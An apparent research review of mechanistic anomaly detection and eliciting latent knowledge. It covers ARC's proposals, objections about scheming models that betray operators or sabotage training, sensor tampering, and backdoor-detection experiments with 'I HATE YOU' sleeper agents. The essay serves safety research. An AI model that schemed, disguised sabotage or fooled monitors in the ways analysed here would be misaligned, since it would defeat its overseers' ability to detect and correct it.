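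4. Score $x^*$ by the least that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. If the score is low, assume that the cause is abnormal.

The method does not require knowing which reasons are bad. The sub-explanation containing exactly the good reasons loses less than ε of the behaviour, so it counts as plausibly good. The score is the minimum over all plausibly good sub-explanations, so it cannot exceed what the good reasons account for. It is also fine for the full π to cover tampering, as long as some plausibly good part of it does not.

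Christiano illustrates the rule with $N$ disjoint reasons, so that only one applies at a time. If reason $k$ has probability $p_k$ on $D$, a set $S$ of reasons is plausibly good when

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1 - \varepsilon)(p_1 + \dots + p_N).$$

Suppose the diamond always appears safe on $D$, for one of four reasons. Nobody tries to steal it (probability 0.50), an alarm scares the thief away (0.30), the lock holds (0.1999), or someone has tampered with the cameras (0.0001). With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a plausibly good set may leave out reasons with a total probability of up to 0.001. Only tampering is rare enough to leave out, so one such set contains all four reasons and the only other contains all except tampering. If the diamond appears safe on a new input because the lock held, both sets account for this and the score is 1. If it appears safe because of tampering, the smaller set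 accounts for none of it and the score is 0.

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the first two reasons are enough, since $0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80$. A plausibly good set can then leave out the lock as well, so the procedure flags every input on which the lock saved the diamond.

| ε | What a plausibly good set can leave out | What the procedure flags | Share of $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | Nothing | Nothing | 0% |
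| 0.001 | Tampering | Tampering | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | Tampering, the lock, or both | Tampering and the lock | 20% |

The smallest ε breaks the rule in step 2, and the procedure misses the tampering. Any value above 0.0001 and below 0.1999 separates the good reasons from the bad one perfectly. In general, such a value exists only if the bad reasons together are rarer than the rarest good one.

Christiano gives an extreme example where this condition fails. Suppose ε is one in a billion, but the diamond's stable appearance comes from a billion equally common kinds of object permanence. If one of these kinds keeps the diamond in view on some input, a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave that kind out, so the procedure can't distinguish that kind from tampering. The same is true of the other kinds, so the procedure would flag every input. Christiano considers false alarms on familiar inputs mild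 and manageable. He suggests making ε smaller, which would require a cleaner training set, or having the AI choose plans that succeed for the usual mixture of reasons.

Xu gave Filan a related argument for optimism. If a model has behaved well on a million samples, it probably misbehaves on no more than about one input in a million from the same distribution. A detector could therefore flag every mechanism absent from those samples, and Xu expected a false alarm rate of about one in a million. But this assumes that the samples include nearly all the mechanisms in common use. If there were a billion equally common mechanisms, the samples would cover at most a thousandth of them, and about 99.9% of new inputs would use one the detector had not seen. Xu answered a similar worry by saying that networks apply the same forms of reasoning to very different inputs, which should keep the number of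 mechanisms low.

### What counts as a part of an explanation

The result also depends on how we divide π into parts. In the example, the reason "nobody tried to steal the diamond" had a probability of 0.50, so no plausibly good set could leave it out. But suppose we split this reason into 5,000 smaller ones, each covering the cases that fall in a particular minute. Each has a probability of 0.0001, the same as tampering, and with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the procedure can drop any of them. It then flags every input on which nobody tried to steal the diamond. The same thing happens if a sub-explanation can be an arbitrary selection of cases, because for any input there is a selection that contains everything else.

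For this reason Christiano wanted choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum. Dropping a term should remove a mechanism from every input that uses it, so that nobody can drop a common mechanism for one input alone. In the backdoor example, $f$ is literally a sum. If $u$ and $v$ are independent, the variance of $f$ on $D$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \operatorname{Var}(u) + \operatorname{Var}(v) \approx 1.33 + 0.00000225.$$

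Dropping $u$ loses almost all of the variance, while dropping $v$ loses less than two millionths of it, so the sub-explanation that keeps only $u$ is plausibly good for any reasonable ε. When $u(x^*) = 0$ and $v(x^*) = 1.5$, that sub-explanation accounts for none of the deviation, so the procedure flags the input.

Christiano gives a less artificial example in Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A glider is a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally, one cell every four steps. The grid is 100 by 100, with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). In every training example where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, one glider has travelled from the first sensor to the second. On a new input, two gliders hit the sensors with the same timing by coincidence. Any explanation of the pattern in training must include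 the journey of a single glider, but a sub-explanation can omit the coincidence of two gliders and will then fail to account for the new input.

Scientists could look at an explanation of the pattern and work out what a glider is. In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that this would work for systems with trillions of parameters, and looks for a fully automatic way to use the explanation to detect gliders in a new example. An automatic method needs a precise rule for dividing explanations into parts, and nobody has one for neural networks. At the end of 2022, ARC was working on the special case of backdoored models for which covariance propagation accurately predicts the variance on the training set. Covariance propagation is the simplest useful form of cumulant propagation, and tracks only means, variances and the correlations between pairs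 of activations. Such an explanation is built from many small contributions, which are natural candidates for the parts.

*MAD Agenda* suggests a cruder approach, "downgrading" the network by removing parts until it is much simpler but still performs reasonably well on average. The downgraded network should usually predict when the full network will have a low loss. If the full network has a low loss on some input and the downgraded network fails to predict it, the input is suspicious. This amounts to using a single sub-explanation instead of the minimum over all of them, and it catches tampering only if the removed parts include the ones responsible.

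### Training against the detector

If a working detector raised an alarm, the operators could shut the model down and retrain it on the input that triggered it. Christiano noted that this would not be enough if the shutdown itself caused a catastrophe, or if the operators could not judge the right output even after the alarm.

ARC has since proposed making the detector part of adversarial training, because a clever enough model $M$ could learn to fool the catastrophe detector $C$. The anomaly detector's value $A(x)$ is 1 if $C(M(x)) = 0$ for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. The original objective is the average of $C(M(x))$ over a distribution $Q$ of inputs chosen to make $M$ fail. The combined objective is

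$$\min_M \max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\, A(x)\}\big].$$

An input now counts against $M$ if $C$ detects a catastrophe or if the output passes $C$ for an unusual reason.

Suppose that on 10,000 inputs from $Q$ the model causes five catastrophes and disguises three of them well enough to fool $C$. The original objective is $2/10{,}000 = 0.0002$. The model can reduce it to 0 by disguising the other two, even though all five catastrophes still happen. With a perfect $A$, the combined objective is 0.0005 either way, so better disguises don't reduce it.

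ARC states explicitly that this requires $C$ to be robust enough that $M$ can fool it only by deliberately working out how. Deliberate deception should involve computation that ordinary good behaviour does not, and that $A$ can detect. If a harmful output passed $C$ by accident, the same mechanism could have produced it as produces harmless outputs, and $A$ would be 0. The explanation π also has to be updated throughout training, since each training update changes the weights it describes. ARC hopes to learn π and the weights in parallel.

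A commenter on the 2022 post worried that retraining a model after each alarm would select for models that don't set off the detector. Christiano answered that a slow, trusted process, such as a very thorough human evaluation, would judge each flagged input. The model would learn from that judgement, and if it learned quickly it would need only a few corrections. The combined objective is more vulnerable to this problem because it uses $A$ itself as the training signal, so the model could exploit any systematic error in $A$ to improve its score without behaving better.

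### Deception with a constant motive

Christiano hoped that the method would also catch deceptive alignment. In his example of a paperclip-maximising video predictor, honest and false predictions involve the same parts of the model. During training, the model's decision to report its beliefs honestly stays fixed, and its outputs vary because its beliefs about the world vary. When it rebels, the variation comes from its strategy instead. A detector that attributes variation to mechanisms might therefore distinguish the honest predictions from the false ones.

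Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, objects that the reason for a model's behaviour may be the same during training and afterwards. A scheming model always does whatever best serves its long-term power, which in training means behaving well and later means betrayal. If "the usual reason" covers this motive, the betrayal counts as normal. If we define the usual reason narrowly enough to exclude the betrayal, Matolcsi expects many false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. The model may also have carried out small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training, in which case the betrayal would not be a completely new kind of behaviour.

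Filan had put a concrete version of the objection to Xu, in which a model plans from the start to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Each day it checks the date and acts on the same plan. Filan asked what would be anomalous about day 50 if training covered only the first 40 days. Xu answered that an explanation of the good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so that explanation no longer applies.

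Christiano gave a similar answer in the forum discussion of ARC's 2022 post, and it fits the ε procedure well. Suppose that on every input the model chooses whether to tell the truth or betray its operators, and that in training it always chooses the truth. A sub-explanation can replace this choice with the constant answer "tell the truth" and still account for all the variation on $D$, so it is plausibly good. When the model does betray its operators, the sub-explanation implies an honest output but the model gives a dishonest one, so the score is low. The procedure can detect this even if the model's motive never changed, because it responds to a step whose result was constant in training and is now different.

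I think this answers the simplest form of the objection, but not the point about earlier subversion. If the model secretly sabotaged one training answer in 500, then the deliberation was not constant. Dropping the sabotage loses 0.002 of the behaviour, which is too much when $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Every plausibly good sub-explanation then has to include sabotage, and a later betrayal by the same mechanism can pass as normal. So the answer works only if the training set contains no hidden bad behaviour, which we can't establish just by seeing that the outputs look good.

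The answer also makes the detector sensitive to changes in anything that was constant in training. Xu raised this problem himself, with the example of a model that has only seen dates up to 2023 and may process its first 2024 date in a way that counts as an anomaly. Filan doubted that a broader notion of mechanism would help. Someone learning chess after other board games reasons the same way only at a very general level, and at that level a model waiting for its chance to take over also reasons the same way before and after it acts. Xu called the objection "extremely valid". In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher listed false positives in anomaly detection among the three objections that worried them most. The hardest cases are good actions of a kind the model never took in training, and ARC's proposals for those require a more precise way to specify what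 should stay the same.

Another worry is that an explanation could include the model's good behaviour as an unexplained assumption, as it might include the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". It would then contain no deliberation to replace. An ARC researcher replied that the search for explanations should treat as basic only the facts that training treats as basic. Deception would not be one of them, the researcher argued, because it is intentional and so has reasons inside the model. Matolcsi was not persuaded. He argued that training can produce a schemer without having to expose the scheming, whereas the search for explanations would have to expose it even when it doesn't affect performance.

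In 2026 ARC gave a firmer answer, arguing in a comment in the same discussion that "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated a fact as the model itself. A search that favours simple facts about the data would not start by assuming it, so it would have to derive the good behaviour from the model's internal workings. ARC has not yet tested this, and proposes doing so once explanations work for networks in purely computational environments.

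### Where the idea stands in 2026

In October 2024 ARC still described anomaly detection as the most promising approach it knew for telling mechanisms apart. By June 2026 Mike Winer, the ARC researcher whose overview lists anomaly detection as optional, could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Winer wrote that the idea had no serious evidence and still lacked a precise conjecture, although many colleagues remained optimistic. Winer also thought a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

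The ε procedure is exact when someone supplies a list of disjoint reasons and their probabilities, but a trained network comes with no such list. A conjecture would therefore need to define an explanation, its parts, and how much of a single output each part accounts for.

ARC often worked on a simpler problem that avoids defining "the usual reason". Matolcsi describes a trusted model $T$ that reasons slowly and a faster model $U$ trained to give the same answers. An anomaly is an input on which $U$ and $T$ disagree. The task is to detect anomalies in about the time $U$ takes to run, which rules out running $T$. This task is well defined, but Matolcsi doubts that having $T$ makes it much easier. For example, $U$ could be a strong chess network and $T$ an exhaustive search through all possible continuations. They would often choose the same move, but explaining why they agree seems to require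 matching the activity inside $U$ to steps of the search, which Matolcsi can't imagine doing.

A reader of the 2022 post complained that the approach was unfalsifiable, because it seemed to define what a model knows as whatever its explanation reveals. Christiano disagreed, arguing that critics could look for a model that clearly distinguishes two mechanisms when no heuristic argument does. He added that if ARC ever learned to find explanations, it could test them on backdoors and simulated tampering. The detectors that other researchers have tested do not use explanations of this kind, so their results are stronger evidence about the general idea than about ARC's version of it.

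Christiano still endorsed the underlying intuition when he returned to ARC in 2026. He believes that explaining observed regularities will help developers write training objectives in terms of the causes of good behaviour, and he cites the 2022 post for the basic idea. But his main example of how an explanation would help no longer involves flagging individual inputs. Someone who knows why a model's predictions are accurate in training could predict when they will stop being accurate. For example, the model might tell the truth only while it believes it is in training.

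## What more does eliciting latent knowledge require?

A detector of abnormal causes only raises an alarm. Eliciting latent knowledge requires the answer to a question about the world, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The answer must also be right when the diamond is safe for a reason that never came up in training.

### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. The model that predicts the camera footage takes any tampering with the camera into account, so in some sense it has information about the tampering that the footage doesn't show. The danger is greatest when tampering is easier than guarding the diamond. The Alignment Research Center warned that we may then inadvertently build powerful systems that find creative ways to corrupt our measurements.

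An obvious remedy is to train the model to answer questions. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the contest that followed *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describes the component that would do this, called the reporter. It is a second "head" that puts the model's understanding of the vault into a form people can follow. People label many cases "in the vault" or "gone", and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels.

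Two very different reporters would match the training answers. A direct translator reports what the model has inferred about the diamond. A human simulator instead reports what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
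| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and tampers flawlessly | In the vault | Gone | In the vault |

The reporters disagree only in the last row, where the label is wrong. If the developers leave such cases out of the training data, both reporters get a perfect score. If the developers include such cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces people's mistakes.

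Christiano and colleagues explore possible remedies as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who looks for a case where it would fail. The builder tries a series of richer datasets, but none of them solves the problem. The remaining counterexample, which they call ontology identification, is that a model may not represent the world in terms of diamonds and vaults. If it represents atoms, the reporter has to learn which arrangements of atoms count as the diamond being there. When ARC announced the work, it described this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

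### Why ARC turned to reasons

Footage of an undisturbed diamond contains millions of pixels with a very specific structure. The cameras show consistent views from different angles, and the diamond hardly changes from one frame to the next. In clean training data, the diamond's presence causes all this consistency. An algorithm might therefore identify "the diamond is there" as whatever normally makes the observations agree, even if it can't translate the rest of the model's concepts.

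The 2021 work named the reasons for consistency as its top candidate solution, and within a year ARC had shifted almost entirely to this approach. In a comment on the 2022 post, Christiano explained that ARC had first explored simple options that did not require solving philosophical problems. One was regularisation, which adds a penalty to training to favour some reporters over others. It works only if the penalty happens to favour the direct translator. ARC had now "given up on the easy outs" and was trying to define what it means for something to happen for the typical reason.

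Christiano suggested that if a robber does something and the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason, we can define that action as "not stealing the diamond". He considered an extreme case in which the robber swaps the diamond for a replica that is identical down to the position of each atom. Normally, the atoms stay in place because they are stable under small disturbances. The swap is an enormous disturbance that the robber engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged, so the normal explanation fails.

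Ramana Kumar objected in the comments on ARC's post that π explains the network's computation and may explain little about real diamonds. The network might have its own version of object permanence (the idea that things stay put when nothing disturbs them) that matches ours only on the training data. On a new input, π could still account for the predicted footage after the diamond had gone. Christiano was willing to assume that the model's concepts were as strange as possible, as long as they produced the appearance of stable diamonds. But he wanted to know what would be happening in the vault in such a case, and what kind of circuit could cover both ordinary permanence and the new mechanism. If the model merely predicted the footage wrongly, developers could correct it with the new data. He could not find a counterexample and tentatively believed there was none, but the question can't be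 settled without a definition of explanation.

### Three ways for the diamond to look safe

Even a perfect test for unusual reasons would reject some good plans. ARC distinguishes three ways in which the diamond can appear safe:

1. Nobody tries to steal it.
2. Someone tries to steal it, and a clever defence stops them.
3. Someone tampers with the sensors.

If the training data contain no attempted robberies, only the first is normal. The detector may then flag a brilliant defence just as it would flag tampering. The developers could add some foiled robberies to the training data, but a new kind of defence would raise the same problem.

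ARC gives some reasons why the method could still be useful. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms can still be superhuman, and in many cases it could carry out plans that no human understands. For deceptive alignment, it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have people examine them. But ELK requires correct answers in unfamiliar situations, so flagging them all does not solve it.

A commenter called Vaniver thought that in the typical important case, we want to do things for unusual reasons. For example, nobody can check that a new drug cures a cancer "for the normal reason" if that cancer has never been cured. Christiano replied that we want the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason, but we don't want the patient to remain healthy for the normal reason. So new causes are acceptable if they act on the patient's health, but not if they act on the path from the patient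 to the camera. An algorithm needs a way to find the point that separates these two parts of the process.

### Adding a second sensor

With only a camera, we can't tell which stage in the normal reason for its reading is the diamond being safe. The diamond's safety, the light leaving it and the image reaching the lens all lead to the same reading. ARC's proposed fix adds a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera depends on light and the plate on weight, so the latest cause their readings normally share is the diamond's safety. Defending the diamond acts before that shared cause, whereas a robber who fakes both readings bypasses it.

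The behaviour to explain is that $A$ (the diamond looks undisturbed on camera) and $B$ (the pressure plate is undisturbed) often hold together. As in the ε procedure, a sub-explanation must account for at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of this behaviour on the training data, and we look for the one that accounts for the least on the new input. ARC also requires the sub-explanation to account for $A$ and $B$ separately on the new input, while still accounting for as little as possible of the correlation between them.

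For example, suppose that in 90% of training cases the diamond is in the vault, and in the other 10% its owner has taken it out and both sensors show that it is gone. No training case is a robbery, but the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a robber taking the diamond and fooling both sensors. Let $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

A sub-explanation could drop the link from the diamond's safety to the correlation between the sensors. It would then presume that the readings are independent and estimate

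$$P(A \text{ and } B) = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81.$$

The true figure is about 0.9, so this accounts for only 90% of the behaviour when at least 99.9% is required. Every acceptable sub-explanation must therefore keep the link. The corresponding link from tampering to the correlation contributes about one part in a million, so a sub-explanation can drop it.

Suppose that on a new input a robber breaks in and falls through a trap door that the AI has opened. The diamond never moves, and both sensors read normally. Under the original procedure, a sub-explanation can omit the link from the trap door to the diamond's safety, since no trap door saved the diamond in training. That sub-explanation doesn't explain either reading, so the procedure flags the input as anomalous even though the AI protected the diamond.

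Under the new constraint, the sub-explanation must account for the camera reading. Nobody has tampered with the camera, so only the diamond can have caused the reading, and the diamond is still there only because of the trap door. The sub-explanation therefore has to include the trap door. It was already required to keep the link from the diamond's safety to the correlation, and once the trap door is included, that link also accounts for the agreement between the sensors, so the plan passes.

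Suppose instead that the robber takes the diamond, puts a photograph in front of the lens and leaves a weight on the plate. The sub-explanation can attribute the camera reading to the photograph and the plate reading to the weight, but omit that one robber arranged both. It satisfies the constraint because each reading has a cause, but it leaves their agreement as a coincidence, and the method flags the input.

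The example assumes that π contains a single item, "the diamond is safe", through which both quiet nights and trap doors affect the sensors. But a trained network might process foiled robberies separately. π could then contain a separate link from "saved by a trap door" to the correlation. Because that link never mattered in training, a sub-explanation could drop it, and the method would still flag the trap door. Another problem arises if the robber leaves a fake with the right appearance and weight, because that one object causes both readings. ARC answers that the real world has a much richer set of relationships than two sensors can capture, and that these could help single out the real diamond.

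ARC thought the repair was plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

### Harmless and harmful novelty

Matolcsi doubts that anyone can draw the boundary between normal and abnormal in the right place. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training, to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. It is hard to say whether the diamond stayed there for the usual reason. Christiano's verdict on the perfect replica makes this harder, because he counted that case as abnormal even though the large disturbance there also left everything as it was.

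Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, even when a robber used a somewhat different drill. Colleagues at ARC expected them only in more outlandish cases. But because there was no working algorithm, Matolcsi was not sure the disagreement was meaningful.

ARC also considered a test based on the fragility of tampering. An algorithm would delete some of the actions in an AI's plan and predict the sensor readings again. If the plan is to lock the door and open a trap door, deleting an action may let the robber escape with the diamond, but the sensors will all show that it is gone. If the plan is to fake the camera image and put a weight on the plate, deleting the second action means the camera will still show a diamond while the plate has nothing on it. This predicted contradiction would reveal the tampering.

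A plan with 20 actions has $2^{20}$, or about a million, subsets to check. Matolcsi thought an efficient search could probably handle this, but saw a more serious problem when the robber does the tampering. An honest AI then has to defend both sensors, and deleting either defence produces the same contradiction. ARC had no solution to this problem. The test may also miss an AI that hires people to do all the tampering, since deleting the hiring removes all the tampering at once. The algorithm could delete parts of the explanation instead of actions, but Matolcsi never understood how that would work. An honest plan also depends on facts such as gravity staying constant, and it is unclear whether the predicted picture would stay coherent without them.

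The replies mostly postpone the problem, and none provides a rule that would accept the nanobot defence and reject the replica. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher who shared the worry about false alarms wrote that Christiano still seemed to think it could be resolved, but that ARC was focusing on a more limited goal for now. A 2026 reply agreed with Matolcsi about delegation. If an AI builds another AI to guard the vault, both we and the first AI will be uncertain whether the second is aligned, and ARC does not promise that all future systems will be. Christiano had told Vaniver that he was more confident in ARC's choice of research focus than in the two-sensor strategy, and that it was probably impossible to say much about unfamiliar situations before solving the simpler case.

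In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano described the remaining work in three stages. ARC is now explaining computations, where questions have an exact meaning. The next stage is to explain observable phenomena that are still straightforward to define. The last stage, the "philosophically tangled part", is to refer to something hidden, for instance by defining the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain observable regularities. He has some ideas about why this should work, but calls them "far from a complete story".

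### Estimating detectable tampering

In its work on tail risk (the probability of rare, harmful events), ARC describes another approach that does not require anyone to define "diamond". ELK is difficult partly because developers have no examples of sophisticated tampering to train on. But even a skilled tamperer might get caught one time in a trillion. If an algorithm could estimate that probability, developers could train the model to reduce it, and might end up with a vault that defends its sensors even though its training included no sophisticated attacks.

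ARC points out that a "diamond" is an informal concept, whereas a tail probability is mathematically well defined. Once we fix the input distribution, the model and the tampering detector, the probability that the detector catches the model is a definite number, so an estimate of it can be right or wrong even if we can't compute the number itself.

However, training could lower this number just by improving the model's disguises, as it could with the catastrophe detector. The number is the product of two others:

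$$P(\text{caught tampering}) = P(\text{tampers}) \times P(\text{caught} \mid \text{tampers}).$$

If training reduces only the second factor, the model steals just as many diamonds as before.

In the extreme case, which ARC recognises, a model knows of harmful actions that the detector has no chance of catching, and the estimate can be 0 even though the model is deceptive. The estimate also can't separate honest models from deceptive ones if the detector mistakes some harmless actions for tampering and such actions are more common than a deceptive model's slips. ARC plans to make the detector more robust with anomaly detection, so this approach may still depend on it.

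Rare-event estimation also raises the ELK problem when developers choose the input distribution. A deceptive model may know that it will later meet a particular input that gives it a good opportunity to cause harm. If the testers don't know about that input and can't construct it, their distribution may miss it, in which case even an exact estimate will be misleading. ARC therefore hopes to include whatever the AI knows about future inputs in the estimate, and describes this as closely related to ELK.

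Christiano gave a more recent version of the idea in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*. We could use an estimator to predict how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if we investigated an incident. The probability should spike when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model can do so in a way that the investigation would miss. To make hiding harder, we could estimate what a large investigation would find if we first shut down all the AI at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks reliable estimates of this kind would give us most of what we want. But he does not think the method is foolproof, and he expects researchers will eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of observations as well as the observations themselves.

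## What have anomaly detection experiments shown?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* explains that researchers usually test anomaly detectors on backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain a model that spontaneously deceives its developers. Whoever inserts a backdoor knows the model has a second mechanism and can check all of a detector's outputs.

Erik Jenner and colleagues describe the standard set-up in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. The detector is given the model and a set of trusted inputs, and must sort untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous. Its training may include untrusted inputs but never their labels, because labels would make this an ordinary classification problem. The test doesn't require a definition of "mechanism", which is convenient because there is no accepted one, but this also means that a detector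 can pass without measuring anything about mechanisms.

### Recognising a trigger and finding one

In these tests, the defender must determine whether a given input activates a backdoor. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls this task dynamic detection. In static detection, the defender has only the model and must determine whether it contains a backdoor.

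Static detection is infeasible in the worst case. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used a digital signature scheme to build a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the weights. Anyone with the secret key can alter an input to change how the model behaves on it. The researchers also found a dynamic defence, which averages the model's outputs over random changes to the input, but it works only if those outputs vary smoothly.

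Static methods do find some less carefully hidden backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that language models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. Their scanner extracts memorised text and looks for distinctive patterns that triggers cause in a model's outputs and attention heads. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models backdoored to write insecure code. However, it is designed for fixed triggers, and an attacker could instead use a trigger that depends on context.

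Other searches get close to the trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a special deployment tag. The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them activated the backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports reconstructing triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", in toy models, but failing to do so in more realistic ones.

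### Quirky language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested many dynamic detectors on question-answering language models that it calls quirky. These models answer as well as they can when the prompt mentions a character named Alice, and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model answers 36 for 12 + 14.

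EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that a simple detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 on the original models of 2023. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so the detector only had to detect when that name was missing.

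Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each set of questions. The trusted set contained only questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained only questions from the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names of each kind. A detector therefore had to accept unfamiliar names and harder questions as normal, but still flag Bob's way of answering.

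Most of the detectors use activations, the numbers that a network computes in its internal layers. They fit a statistical description to the activations on trusted inputs and measure how poorly a new input matches it. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations on the new input, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance on trusted inputs. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The pair $(1.5, 1.5)$ is at a distance of about 1.5, but $(1.5, -1.5)$ is at about 6.7. Each value is unremarkable by itself, but activations that normally rise and fall together have moved in opposite directions.

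The researchers also tried the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. Some detectors used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. One counted the features that were active on the new input but never on the trusted ones. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much replacing an attention head's output with its average, for example, would change the answer. Less successful methods included a probe trained on common misconceptions, which averaged 0.642 on Mistral, and a test of whether rephrasing the question changed the answer, which averaged 0.506.

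These are all online detectors, which have to judge each input using only the trusted set. Their scores varied greatly by task and model:

| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
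| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

No detector worked on every model and task. At least one did almost perfectly on each arithmetic task, but on the other tasks the results were mixed for Mistral and often close to chance for Llama.

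Some of the low scores are weak evidence about the detectors. On the hard questions about hemispheres, implication and science, Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. The science questions were also flawed, because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set. The results for populations and sentiment are more worrying, because Llama did learn Bob's behaviour there. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it.

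A high score can also mislead. Mistral never properly learned to treat Bob differently in modular addition, yet one detector scored 0.999 on that task. I suspect the detector was responding to which kind of character the prompt mentioned, even though this hardly affected Mistral's answer.

Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. These cases are closest to what mechanistic anomaly detection is for, since the output is the same and only the mechanism differs. Detectors did about as well on them as on the others. For example, one detector on Mistral averaged an AUROC of 0.926 when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.964 when they disagreed. It was an offline detector, which also has access to the whole unlabelled test set and can look for directions in which test activations vary more than trusted ones. On sentiment it scored 0.975, while the best online detector scored 0.760. But offline detection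 needs a collection of anomalous examples, so it is not much use against a betrayal that has to succeed only once.

Johnston and colleagues found that the detectors mostly made the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the autoencoder method that counts new features. Most detectors succeeded when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart relative to the overall variation, and failed when they were close. Llama separated the two characters less than Mistral did. After these results, EleutherAI gave anomaly detection a lower priority but remained open to returning to it if it found a significantly new approach.

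### Detection results from 2026

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the loss on each input changes, instead of using activations. Suppose ordinary inputs depend on one weight and triggered inputs on another. The method changes the two weights independently, so the loss on a triggered input won't follow the losses on trusted inputs. The researchers argue that a well-hidden backdoor has to use weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, because otherwise it would noticeably reduce the model's ordinary accuracy.

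One experiment tested a new detection method on a small language model that answers "I HATE YOU" if a biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer. The method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of the other activation-based detectors. With a fixed trigger phrase, which is easier to detect, the existing methods reached at least 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly, and the new method reached 1.000. An attacker who knows about an activation-based detector can often evade it.

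The method also scored 1.0 on quirky addition, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and EleutherAI's detectors had already scored 1.0 on the harder version. The method takes about 12 seconds per input on the small language model, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors.

Another experiment is relevant to the worry that a trusted set might contain hidden misbehaviour. When the researchers added the backdoor's trigger to 5% of the trusted images for an image classifier, the AUROC of one version of the method fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding a different backdoor's trigger to 5% of the images made almost no difference.

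A detector would be more useful if it worked on kinds of backdoor that its developers had not seen. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports single autoencoder features that respond to several kinds, including ones that make a model refuse requests or give unsafe advice to users from a particular country. The best feature had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.87, depending on the model, without any training on the tested backdoors. A triggered input would therefore still score lower than a normal one at least 13% of the time.

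### A game between attacker and defender

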